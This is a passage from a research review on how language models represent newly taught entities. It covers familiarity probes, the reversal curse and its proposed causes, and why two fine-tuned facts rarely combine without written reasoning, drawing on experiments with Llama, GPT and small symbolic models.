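Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in models they had fine-tuned in two stages. They measured six properties of each activation vector, including its length and largest value, and sorted the examples into bins by all six at once. They discarded examples until each bin held equal numbers from both stages, and trained new probes on the rest. At eight of the last ten token positions, balancing the bins hurt accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random.

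Balancing seven measures of the model's output, such as its uncertainty about the next token, gave a similar result, with a stronger effect at the same two positions. The researchers also sampled 20 continuations from each position and balanced how uncertain and varied they were. This lowered the probes' scores by several percentage points at most positions, so the model's confidence may explain some of the probes' success, but far from all of it.

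The forum post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that, in the same Llama model, a linear formula could estimate from the activations how strongly the model had predicted the token it was now reading. In most of the later layers, the formula explained over 60% of the variation in prediction strength. If the model predicts the tokens of recent aliases better, that difference alone could distinguish them from old ones. However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced measures of how well the model had predicted earlier tokens, the probes barely changed at most positions.

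These controls make any single simple cause unlikely. But the researchers did not identify what the signal is, and they balanced one family of measures at a time, so several families together might explain more of it.

### Comparison with the features for pretrained entities

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a link with the known-entity and unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found. On their account, those features may be a coarse view of a richer record of training, or both may reflect some form of confidence. The two signals differ in several ways:

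| | Training-order axis | Known and unknown features |
|---|---|---|
| Model | After fine-tuning on the names | Without such fine-tuning |
| Names | Random aliases | Real players, films, cities and songs |
| How researchers found it | Difference between group averages | Single features from a sparse autoencoder |
| Where they read it | Mainly the end of the question | The last token of the name |
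| Effect on behaviour | Not tested | Changes refusals when increased very strongly |

A difference between two groups' averages includes everything that distinguishes the groups, whether or not it relates to familiarity. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not report a direct comparison of the axis with the features, so the two might overlap a great deal or hardly at all. Comparing where Cleopatra's real name and her alias fall on the axis would also be informative, since the model has learned about the same person under both names.

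A difference of averages can still behave like a familiarity signal. Brzezinka built one in Google's Gemma-4-12B by subtracting the average for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. Pushing famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered their refusal rate from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies for them. Random pushes of the same size produced garbled text.

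The pushes were also much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues, which were about twice the length of the activation vector. Brzezinka's formula implies that a push of about 13% of the vector's length stopped the refusals, and one of 39% made the model refuse every time. However, the experiment used only 42 athletes per group, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to build it. A similar experiment with the training-order axis would show whether moving a taught alias along that axis changes whether the model answers or refuses.

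Brzezinka comes closest to a before-and-after measurement on real names by comparing two models with their versions from before the extra Polish training. The correlation between familiarity and popularity rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. These correlations cover all the names together, so they don't show what happened to any entity that first appeared in the added text. Each model also had its own probe, so the underlying direction may also have changed.

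### The missing measurement

The obvious experiment is to find the known and unknown features in a model, then fine-tune it on invented entities and check whether those same features now classify the entities as known. No published study seems to do this or to measure the attributes rate at a taught name.

The experiment looks feasible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues have already fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Ferrando and colleagues found the features. The main technical risk is that a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately. Also running the autoencoder on untaught aliases would show how much of any change comes from this loss of accuracy.

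Several studies come close to measuring how familiar a name looks inside a model after the model learns about it. *MoRFI* (2026) uses seven fine-tuning datasets of equal size, in which the share of facts the model didn't already know ranges from 0 to 100%. It looks for traces of new knowledge by using sparse autoencoders to identify features that change steadily as that share rises. This compares models with different training data rather than tracking how one name changes as a model learns about it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also varies the share of unknown facts, but it measures the model's attention to entity names rather than whether those names look familiar inside the model.

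Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued the pretraining of small GPT-2, Llama and Phi models on biographies of invented people. They converted the activations at each layer into predicted tokens and found that the right answer appeared in earlier layers as training continued. They conclude that the middle and later layers first learn to extract facts, and the lower layers then learn to add information to the representations of the names.

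The evidence for that enrichment is indirect. Ou and colleagues converted the activations at the last token of the prompt, not at the name. They inferred the enrichment partly because recall kept improving after the set of the model's important connections had largely settled. A growing store of facts at the name could explain this, but so could improved processing elsewhere.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) provides a baseline for names a model has never learned. It subtracts one prompt's vocabulary readout from another's, which removes what the two have in common. Isaac Newton's name yields "gravity" and "Laws", and Marie Curie's yields "Radiation". The invented name "Kessler" yields pieces of the name and unrelated words such as "lake". Comparing the readouts from before and after a model is taught about Kessler would show whether the taught facts appear in them.

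Asking a model whether it recognises a name is a poor substitute for examining its internals. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of made-up names as belonging to a specific person.

### Making known people unfamiliar

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from the opposite direction. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, they tried to make models forget real people by making those people's names look unknown.

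They first found known-entity and unknown-entity features for people, much as Ferrando and colleagues had. They then gave the model only the target's name and trained it to reduce a penalty computed at the name's last token:

penalty = Σ(known features) max(z + c, 0) + Σ(unknown features) max(c − z, 0)

Here *z* is the feature's value before the autoencoder's activation function, and *c* sets how far training pushes *z* from zero. The penalty reaches zero when *z* is at most −*c* for every known-entity feature and at least *c* for every unknown-entity feature. Each model update is for one randomly chosen layer.

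Across 100 people, the share of test questions answered correctly fell from 81.1% to 46.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 80.1% to 57.1% for Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy on related knowledge that the models were supposed to keep fell by only 0.4 and 1.5 points, respectively. With the best of the other methods, the models still answered 56.9% and 71.6% of the test questions correctly.

Yamashita and colleagues also measured the attributes rate for 20 people, after training long enough to suppress nearly all the right answers. Their method greatly reduced the rate in the middle and later layers of Llama. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make certain text less likely, left the rate almost unchanged, so the model's representation of the name still contained many words related to the person. Gradient ascent weakened the known-entity features somewhat but did not activate the unknown-entity ones.

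These results show that further training can change a name from familiar to unfamiliar, as measured by the recognition features, and that the readable facts can decline too. They don't show that the lost familiarity caused the loss of facts, because the method changes many features in many layers, and some of those features may carry facts themselves. The attribute rates also come from models trained well past the point where the researchers would normally have stopped to protect other knowledge.

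The gradient ascent result may be more relevant to taught entities, because ordinary fine-tuning also trains a model on text without directly targeting its internal features. If training can remove answers while leaving the name's representation largely intact, it might also add answers without making that representation resemble a pretrained entity's.

### Familiar names with few facts attached

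Familiarity and knowledge can come apart even for pretrained entities. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* compared them in four Polish models, using the same 42 famous athletes. In every model, the spread of activity separated the famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.95 and 0.98. Factual accuracy was a different story:

| Model size (parameters) | Athletes with five fully correct answers out of five | With a more lenient marking scheme |
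|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model registered the footballer Robert Lewandowski and the others as familiar but could not describe any of them reliably. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements. The strict scores are somewhat too harsh because the marking also penalised answers cut off by the length limit, but the lenient scores also rise steeply.

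The same could be true of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' aliases. Their probes detect that the model was trained on "xyzab" and roughly when, but the researchers did not test whether "queen" or "1st century BC" can be decoded from the model's representation of the alias. A name could become detectable in this way just by appearing often in the training text.

One test would be to train a model on the same number of sentences for each of two groups of aliases, with facts in one group's sentences and only mentions that state no facts in the other's. If both groups ended up at the same place on the familiarity axis, the axis would be measuring exposure alone. A model may also answer correctly about an entity whose name it still represents as unfamiliar, if it retrieves the taught fact only at the last token of the prompt.

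## Why taught facts often cannot be recalled in reverse

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a name and tested whether it could supply a fact. The reversal curse appears when the model gets the fact and has to supply the name. A person who has read that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can say both what Hawthorne composed and who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but a fine-tuned model can usually answer only the question that follows the order of its training text.

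### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented celebrities, each with a unique description, such as the director of a particular film. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

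The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new wordings:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues also checked whether training on name-first sentences had made the correct name more likely after its description. They detected no difference between the correct name's probability and that of a random name from the training data. This test could have detected partial learning of the reverse fact even when the model's answer was wrong.

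Larger models, different training settings and a dataset more than ten times the size did not help models recall facts in reverse. Rewording, which helped a lot in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, didn't help here because every rewording kept the original order. Models could reverse a fact when the sentence was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logical step. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure to reverse facts with invented biographies.

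The researchers then looked for the same gap in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. This is probably because people usually mention celebrities' parents in texts about the celebrities, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data.

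### The gap in newer models

The gap is much smaller in newer models, at least for well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They considered only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage leading up to them. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the direction of the Wikipedia text and 74% in reverse. All but one model did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

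The gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only struggle to recall it in reverse.

Multiple-choice questions are weak evidence for that, however. If one of the options is Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis" and check whether the band played its first gig at the venue in the question, which requires only the direction it learned. Written reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model propose names and check them. Pretraining texts other than Wikipedia may also state these facts in the opposite order.

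More recent models still fail to recall facts in reverse after fine-tuning on only one order. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports near-zero reverse accuracy in Gemma 3 4B after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the training data included other facts in both orders.

### Training changes that help

The most direct remedy is to train on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once normally and once reversed, with chosen pieces such as names left intact in the reversed version. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

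Another approach changes what the model has to predict. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma to write out each full sentence from a copy with some words hidden. This raised reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45.0%. BERT-Large, an older model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, reached 86.4%.

The gain depended on which words were hidden during training. When these never included the entity that the reverse question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods. To answer "Who directed this film?", these models had to be trained to predict the director, and training them to predict the film was not enough.

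Even the successful models may have stored two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared internal activity at the point where the model answers a forward question with activity where it answers the reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive relationship between them. This suggests separate storage, but the model is about to output a different name in each case, so its activity would probably differ somewhat even if it had stored the fact only once.

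### An entity as subject and as answer

The earlier findings about storage suggest why order matters so much. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" has to predict the film from the name, so training can add information about the film to the vector at "Barrington", a process called subject enrichment.

Now suppose the model trains on "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". This time it has to predict the name from the title. Training can add the composer to the title's vector, or teach the late layers to output "Uriah" at the end of the prompt. But no text follows Hawthorne's name, so this sentence doesn't train the model to add the composition to the name's vector.

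Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation. Training on "A is B" may add information about B to the representation of A, but it corrects only the prediction of B from A, which does not prepare the model to predict A from B later.

Nief and colleagues' grafting experiments are consistent with this explanation, since using the new weights only at the last token was largely enough for the model to produce a missing reverse fact. The reverse fact therefore behaved like an additional entry, which the model could store in a different place from the original.

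### One vector for each entity

If this explanation is right, a model should be better at recalling facts in reverse when an entity has the same representation as a subject and as an answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this by removing names. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts made of three symbols: an entity, a relation and another entity. Each entity had one learned vector, and the model chose its answer from all the entity and relation vectors.

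The facts used six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife" and "husband". The researchers trained the model on both directions of every fact about one set of entities, so it could learn which relations were opposites. For a separate set, they trained it on one randomly chosen direction of each fact and tested it on the other.

They scored the models by *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages a score of 1 for each correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Across models with 1 to 18 layers and training sets of 2,500 to 100,000 entities, the results ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. These are the best scores each model reached at any point in a very long training run, so they somewhat overstate performance. Even so, an ordinary transformer that predicts the next symbol can learn to reverse facts.

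Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. By default, ten entities shared each token. The model now had to read and produce two-token names, and its accuracy on reversed facts dropped to 0.0%, regardless of its depth. Using the same vectors for input and output tokens didn't help, presumably because this links the input and output representations of each token in a name, not those of the whole entity.

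Researchers have proposed two causes for the failure to recall facts in reverse. *Inconsistency* means that the model represents an entity one way when it reads the name in the early layers and another way when it prepares to output the name in the late layers. *Entanglement* means that learning about one entity also changes the representations of others. Researchers have also proposed the same kind of inconsistency for bridge entities, which a model must first find as an answer and then use as a subject.

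### How learning about one name moves another

Wang and Sun show how entanglement arises with a short calculation. Take two people, Tom Smith and Tom Stone. The early layers convert their names into two vectors, *a* and *b*, and the last step in that conversion is an MLP. Each hidden unit in the MLP has an output vector, *v*, which all names share. A name's vector is the sum of these outputs, weighted by how strongly the name activates each unit:

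a = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

b = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + β₃v₃

Suppose "Tom Smith" activates units 1 and 2, so α = (1, 1, 0), and "Tom Stone" activates units 2 and 3, so β = (0, 1, 1). Unit 2 might respond to "Tom".

Let *p* be the direction in which *a* should move to reduce the model's error, and *q* the same for *b*. Training can't move *a* or *b* directly. It can only change the shared output vectors, and with learning rate η, each one changes by η(αᵢp + βᵢq). The names' vectors therefore change as follows:

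change in a = η(α·α)p + η(α·β)q

change in b = η(β·β)q + η(α·β)p

The term α·β measures how much the two names' activations overlap. Here α·α and β·β are both 2, and α·β is 1. Let η = 0.1, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1). Then:

- v₁ changes by (0.1, 0), v₂ by (0.1, 0.1) and v₃ by (0, 0.1).
- Tom Smith's vector, v₁ + v₂, changes by (0.2, 0.1).
- Tom Stone's vector, v₂ + v₃, changes by (0.1, 0.2).

Tom Smith's vector should have moved only in the first dimension, but it also moved half as far in the direction meant for Tom Stone. If the training step had involved only Tom Smith, *q* would be zero, and Tom Stone's vector would still have moved by (0.1, 0). If the names' activations did not overlap, α·β would be zero, and training on one name would not have moved the other's vector.

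The calculation covers a single layer, treats the activations as fixed and leaves out the residual connection. In a real model, each layer adds its own distortions. Overlap can be useful when related entities share structure, but here it arises because the entities happen to share a first name.

Entanglement can't explain the whole failure, though. The same mixing occurs when a model learns forward facts, and models learn those very well.

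### A model that predicts entities instead of names

To separate the two causes, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to build a model that predicts a vector representing the answer instead of spelling out its name. Its recognition module converts each name into a vector, and its semantic module uses the subject and relation to predict the answer's vector. Training pulls this prediction towards the recognition module's vector for the right answer and away from the vectors of other entities in the same batch. An entity's vector therefore comes from the recognition module whether the entity is the subject or the answer.

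This design learned to reverse facts about named entities, but did worse as the model became deeper. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank:

| Layers in the recognition module | Semantic module equally deep | Three times as deep | Six times as deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

This is consistent with distortions accumulating from layer to layer. Performance also fell sharply when more entities shared each name token. In some deeper models, it dropped almost to zero when 20 entities shared each token.

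Making the layers wider helped only a little, but replacing the recognition module with a memory layer, which has a huge number of units but activates only a few at a time, helped much more. The memory layer gives each name practically its own slot, so α·β is close to zero. The wide version had almost as many effective parameters as the memory layer, so the improvement probably didn't come from greater capacity.

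When Wang and Sun added memory layers to a standard model that spells out its answers, the model still could not recall facts in reverse. Separating the names helps only once the model represents each entity consistently, so inconsistency appears to be the main obstacle.

The design isn't a ready-made replacement for current language models, because the researchers had to specify where in the model an entity's representation should be, and the memory layer relies on each entity having exactly one name. Learning would be harder if the model had to map both "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" to the same person.

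### Short names and long names in a pretrained model

Wang and Sun trained all their models from scratch, but Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented marriages (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*). After training on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", the model almost never named Bob's wife. The researchers then added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated each original fact six times. Reverse accuracy rose to about 50%, although no sentence stated that Bob's wife is Alice.

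The added sentences make Alice an answer as well as a subject, which may help connect the two roles. The wording mattered a great deal, and "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so it would answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names and only 10% for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's results, since a one-token name already has its own vector. But the one-token names were numbers such as "34", which may differ from ordinary names in other ways. *DiffER* (2026) describes a similar problem in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. These models still fail on some reversed questions, partly because they treat the pieces of a name like "Harry Potter" as separate items.

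### Which explanation fits best

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained from scratch can know which relations are opposites and still do poorly at recalling facts in reverse. After training on text of the form "A is the father of B", the best models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time. The text never called B a son, but the question and its answer name A before B, as the text did. Accuracy was far lower on "Who is the father of B?", which repeats the word from the text but reverses the order. When Zhu and colleagues stated facts about people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost vanished.

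The order in which a fact is stated therefore matters, and many researchers have looked for the cause in the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to attribute the failure partly to this objective. A model that predicts text from left to right never practises predicting A from B if A always comes first. Ma and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer model, training on forward facts alone gives the right name no advantage over the other candidates. For the proof, they fix the attention pattern and assume that opposite relations have opposite vectors.

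The objective can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun's models without names also predicted only what came next, yet they learned to reverse facts. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the other side. They trained one-layer diffusion models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. These models did practise predicting the earlier letter from the later one, but how well they coped with the reversed order depended on how they represented position:

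| How the model represents position | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Adds position to each token's vector | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotates the vectors used to compute attention (common in current models) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Adjusts attention scores by distance only | 99.7% | 99.8% |

These figures are for sequences of ten tokens. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 0% in reverse. All three rows used the same objective, so the objective can't explain the differences between them. Jeon and colleagues attribute the differences to whether the model stores the link between two letters independently of their positions. If it does, it can use what it learned in one order when tested in the other.

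*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) attributes the failure to a bias in how models recall facts. If this means that the model has stored the reverse link but has difficulty recalling it, the explanation is hard to reconcile with Berglund and colleagues' finding that the correct name was no more likely than a random one. It could also mean that the model stores the fact under one name and can recall it only when given that name, which is close to Wang and Sun's account. Multiple-choice questions can't distinguish between these two interpretations because they include the missing name in the prompt.

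Together, the experiments suggest that the objective determines the direction in which a model is trained to recall a fact, and the model's representations determine whether that training carries over to the other direction. The evidence for the role of representations is strongest in small models with artificial data, and is still mostly indirect in large pretrained models.

### The same weakness in pretrained entities

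Models also have trouble reversing facts from pretraining, as GPT-4's difficulty with the parents of celebrities and GPT-5's nine-point gap show, so a taught entity that fails in reverse isn't necessarily different from a pretrained one. The near-zero accuracy after fine-tuning looks much worse than either, but the facts appeared in only one order in the fine-tuning text, whereas well-known facts often appear in both orders in pretraining text.

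A fair comparison would match the taught facts with pretrained facts that the model had also seen in only one order. The parents of celebrities are probably the closest available case, but some of the 33% that GPT-4 got right may come from texts that name the parent first. Until researchers make that comparison with a model whose pretraining text they can search, they can't tell from the size of the gap whether fine-tuning stores facts in a more one-sided way than pretraining does.

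## Why two taught facts rarely combine without written reasoning

A model that can't reverse a fact has learned an entity as an answer but can't use it as a subject. Two-hop questions require a similar switch halfway through. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model must first find the spouse as an answer and then use the spouse as the subject of another fact. Models can usually do this when they write out the intermediate step, but they have difficulty when they must answer immediately and so have to do both steps internally.

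### Russ, Hay and Showing

The main experiments on taught facts are in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024, revised 2025). The paper uses 693 invented triplets, each containing a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. Every name is a single token in Llama 3, so that model doesn't have to assemble names from fragments, which was a major obstacle to reversing facts.

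The researchers wrote each question and answer in 30 wordings, which gave 68,580 training examples:

| Triplets | Single facts | Two-hop questions with written reasoning | Two-hop questions, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 for practice | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 for testing | Training | Test | Test |

The practice triplets gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the test triplets, the two facts were always in separate documents, so no text connected Russ with Showing.

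Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly. They answered most test questions correctly when they could first write out the linking fact, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay, although GPT-4o did worse at this than GPT-4o-mini. Without written reasoning, all four performed at chance level.

The models also had no partial knowledge that the accuracy score missed. Throughout training, Llama and Qwen assigned the right city nearly the same probability as a random city from the test set. Llama stayed at chance whether or not its training included two-hop practice questions.

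### Two remedies that failed

One possible cause is the order of the layers that store the two facts, which mattered in Feng and colleagues' experiments. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage to Hay, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if the model stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so layer order alone should leave accuracy at around 50%.

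Balesni and colleagues tested this by trying to make Llama store the first fact in earlier layers than the second. They taught the marriages while training only layers 0–12, then the birthplaces while training only layers 12–24, and then the two-hop questions while training every layer. They ran this cycle twice to limit forgetting. The right answers became slightly more probable, but the model still performed close to chance. Training in stages also damaged recall of the single facts, so the test was imperfect.

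The other remedy was to train the model's activations directly. On each two-hop question, an extra penalty pushed the activation at the last token of a phrase like "Russ's spouse" towards Hay. The researchers applied the penalty at layer 10 of 32 and tried two versions. One converted the activation into scores for each token in the vocabulary and penalized a low score for "Hay". The other penalized low similarity to the vector the model uses when it reads "Hay".

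Neither version improved the answers the model gave without written reasoning. The penalty fell to zero on the practice questions but stayed close to chance level on the test questions, so the model had only memorised which spouse to represent for each practice question. This remedy failed at the first hop, so it can't show whether a model that had found Hay at layer 10 could then have found Showing.

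### Three conditions in which models succeed

Llama did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. When facts about three other triplets separated them, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten triplets between them, accuracy fell to chance, though the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than a random one. These results are weak evidence that the model combines facts, because training on a document that contains both names can link Russ directly to Showing. A model that output any city from the right document would also beat chance.

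Llama also had some success without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, shuffled among facts about ten other triplets. The model can then attend to both facts in the prompt and doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights.

The third condition is more informative because it mixes taught and pretrained knowledge. Balesni and colleagues created 17 datasets, each linking about 20 invented people to real entities. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama had already learned some facts about Scala in pretraining, such as that Martin Odersky created it. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model who created Nadia's favourite language, without naming it.

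| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nadia's favourite language (taught) | Over 99% |
| Creator of Scala (pretrained) | About 65% |
| Creator of Nadia's favourite language (both) | About 20% |

These averages cover 63 kinds of question, and accuracy varied widely between them. The model can't combine a fact it can't recall, so the realistic ceiling was about 65%, and the model reached roughly a third of that. Nadia doesn't exist, so the model can't have memorised the combined answer in pretraining. The researchers also found that differences in learning rate, number of passes or rewording did not explain why this worked and the fully invented version didn't.

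Twenty percent is not clearly low compared with results for pretrained entities. The forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions about real facts, while the much newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But newer models are clearly much better at combining pretrained facts, and the chance-level result for Russ and Hay comes from models released in 2024.

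### A taught head and a taught bridge

In the mixed case, Llama sometimes used a fine-tuned fact about Nadia to reach a pretrained fact about Scala. Balesni and colleagues point out that we can't explain this result by supposing that models represent fine-tuned facts in a form they can't use for further steps.

They suggest instead that the problem lies with the bridge entity. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training shapes the internal state from which it outputs "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, training shapes how it processes "Hay" as an input. Training on these two facts doesn't force the two representations to match. A model that finds Hay internally may therefore have a representation that lets it write the name but not look up the birthplace. Wang and Sun proposed the same kind of inconsistency to explain the reversal curse.

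Writing the name down solves this problem because "Hay" then becomes an ordinary input token and passes through all the layers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) proposes the same explanation for real facts, with some evidence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told to think step by step but only internally, the model combined 6.1% of the facts. When it wrote out its reasoning, 96.0% of its failures involved naming the wrong bridge entity, so it rarely went wrong after naming the right one.

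In the mixed case, the bridge is Scala, which appeared in the pretraining data as both a subject and an answer. Fine-tuning only has to connect Nadia to Scala. Nadia is the *head entity*, the one named in the question, so she only needs to work as a subject. A taught bridge such as Hay has to work as both, with a representation that carries over from one role to the other.

However, the two experiments differ in more than the bridge, since Hay's birthplace is also a new fact, while the creator of Scala is an old one. Feng and colleagues' second-hop dataset helps separate the two differences because it paired a new fact, the name of Tokyo's mayor, with a familiar bridge.

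| Bridge | First fact | Second fact | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay (taught) | Taught | Taught | Chance level |
| Scala (pretrained) | Taught | Pretrained | About 20% correct |
| Tokyo (pretrained) | Pretrained | Taught | Mean rank of 1.80, where guessing gives about 9.5 |

A taught fact can therefore serve as either hop when the bridge entity is familiar, though the ranking test for Tokyo was lenient. The remaining explanations are that models struggle when the bridge entity itself is taught, or that they struggle to combine any two taught facts.

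To separate them, a researcher could teach a model that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and that Scala's mascot is a heron, then ask for the mascot of her favourite language. Success would suggest that the model fails in the fully invented case because the entity linking the two facts is new to it, unlike Scala. Dai and colleagues asked similar questions, which combined two taught facts about real entities such as genes and drugs, and one small Qwen model answered few of them correctly. But many of those entities were probably obscure, so the model may not have known the linking entities well before it was taught the facts.

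The mixed case is encouraging for a taught head entity such as Nadia. Something the model retrieves from her name must be close enough to its existing representation of Scala for the rest of the model to use it. But one usable link would be enough for this, as in Feng and colleagues' first-hop questions, so the model may still represent Nadia far less richly than a real programmer.

### Checking the mismatch in small models

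Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the proposed mismatch more directly. They trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on symbolic facts that led from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. They then took the model's activation when it was about to output *b* and inserted it where the model would normally read *b* in a question about the second fact. If the model represented *b* the same way in both places, it should have answered *c*, but it failed completely.

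The researchers then added training examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself, like the sentences that helped Ma and colleagues' model reverse facts. With these *identity bridges*, models began to answer two-hop questions, though none appeared in training.

But they seem to have done so through a direct link from *a* to *c*. A simplified case with one entity of each kind shows how such a link can form. Let the table give the score that each input contributes to each possible answer:

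| Input | Score for answer *b* | Score for answer *c* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | x |
| *b* | y | 1 |

Learning the two facts sets the scores of 1. The model can answer the two-hop question if *x* is high, but no training example sets *x*. In the one-layer model that Lin and colleagues analyse, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is a measure of how much independent structure it contains. For values of *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, the norm is:

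√(4 + (x − y)²)

Without the identity bridge, *y* can take any value, so the norm is equally small whenever *x* equals *y*, and training has no particular tendency to raise *x*. The identity bridge sets *y* to 1, and the norm is then smallest when *x* is also 1. The input *a* becomes linked to *c* because this link makes the row for *a* identical to the row for *b*.

Lin and colleagues prove a fuller version of this result for many entities, and *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves in another simplified setting that two-hop reasoning fails without identity bridges. In practice, the effect weakened with more complex data, and accuracy fell in every architecture the researchers tried when each subject had up to nine two-hop answers instead of one.

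They also found signs of direct links in large pretrained models after fine-tuning on single facts. They gave these models prompts that left out the middle step, such as asking which city a novel "was born" in instead of where its author was born. When a model had learned to answer the proper two-hop question, the author's birthplace usually became more probable after the faulty prompt too. So some of Llama's success with Nadia could come from a direct link between Nadia and Martin Odersky that formed during fine-tuning. The model would still have needed its knowledge of Scala to form that link, but it wouldn't be taking two steps when it answered.

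### Facts that work only as the first step

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch on symbolic facts. Some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, while others appeared only by themselves. After long training, the model could use the isolated facts as the first hop of new questions but never as the second. This difference fits the mixed case well.

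The researchers then removed certain facts from the second hop of all training questions while leaving them in the first. The model failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, and did as well as before on the others. Learning a fact and using it as the first hop did not enable the model to use it as the second.

On this account, the model can use the fact about Nadia's favourite language because it is a first hop, and the model has probably already used facts about Scala as second hops in pretraining. Hay's birthplace has never been a second hop in training. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a new fact about the mayor of Tokyo still worked as a second hop, which suggests that the rule is less strict in large pretrained models.

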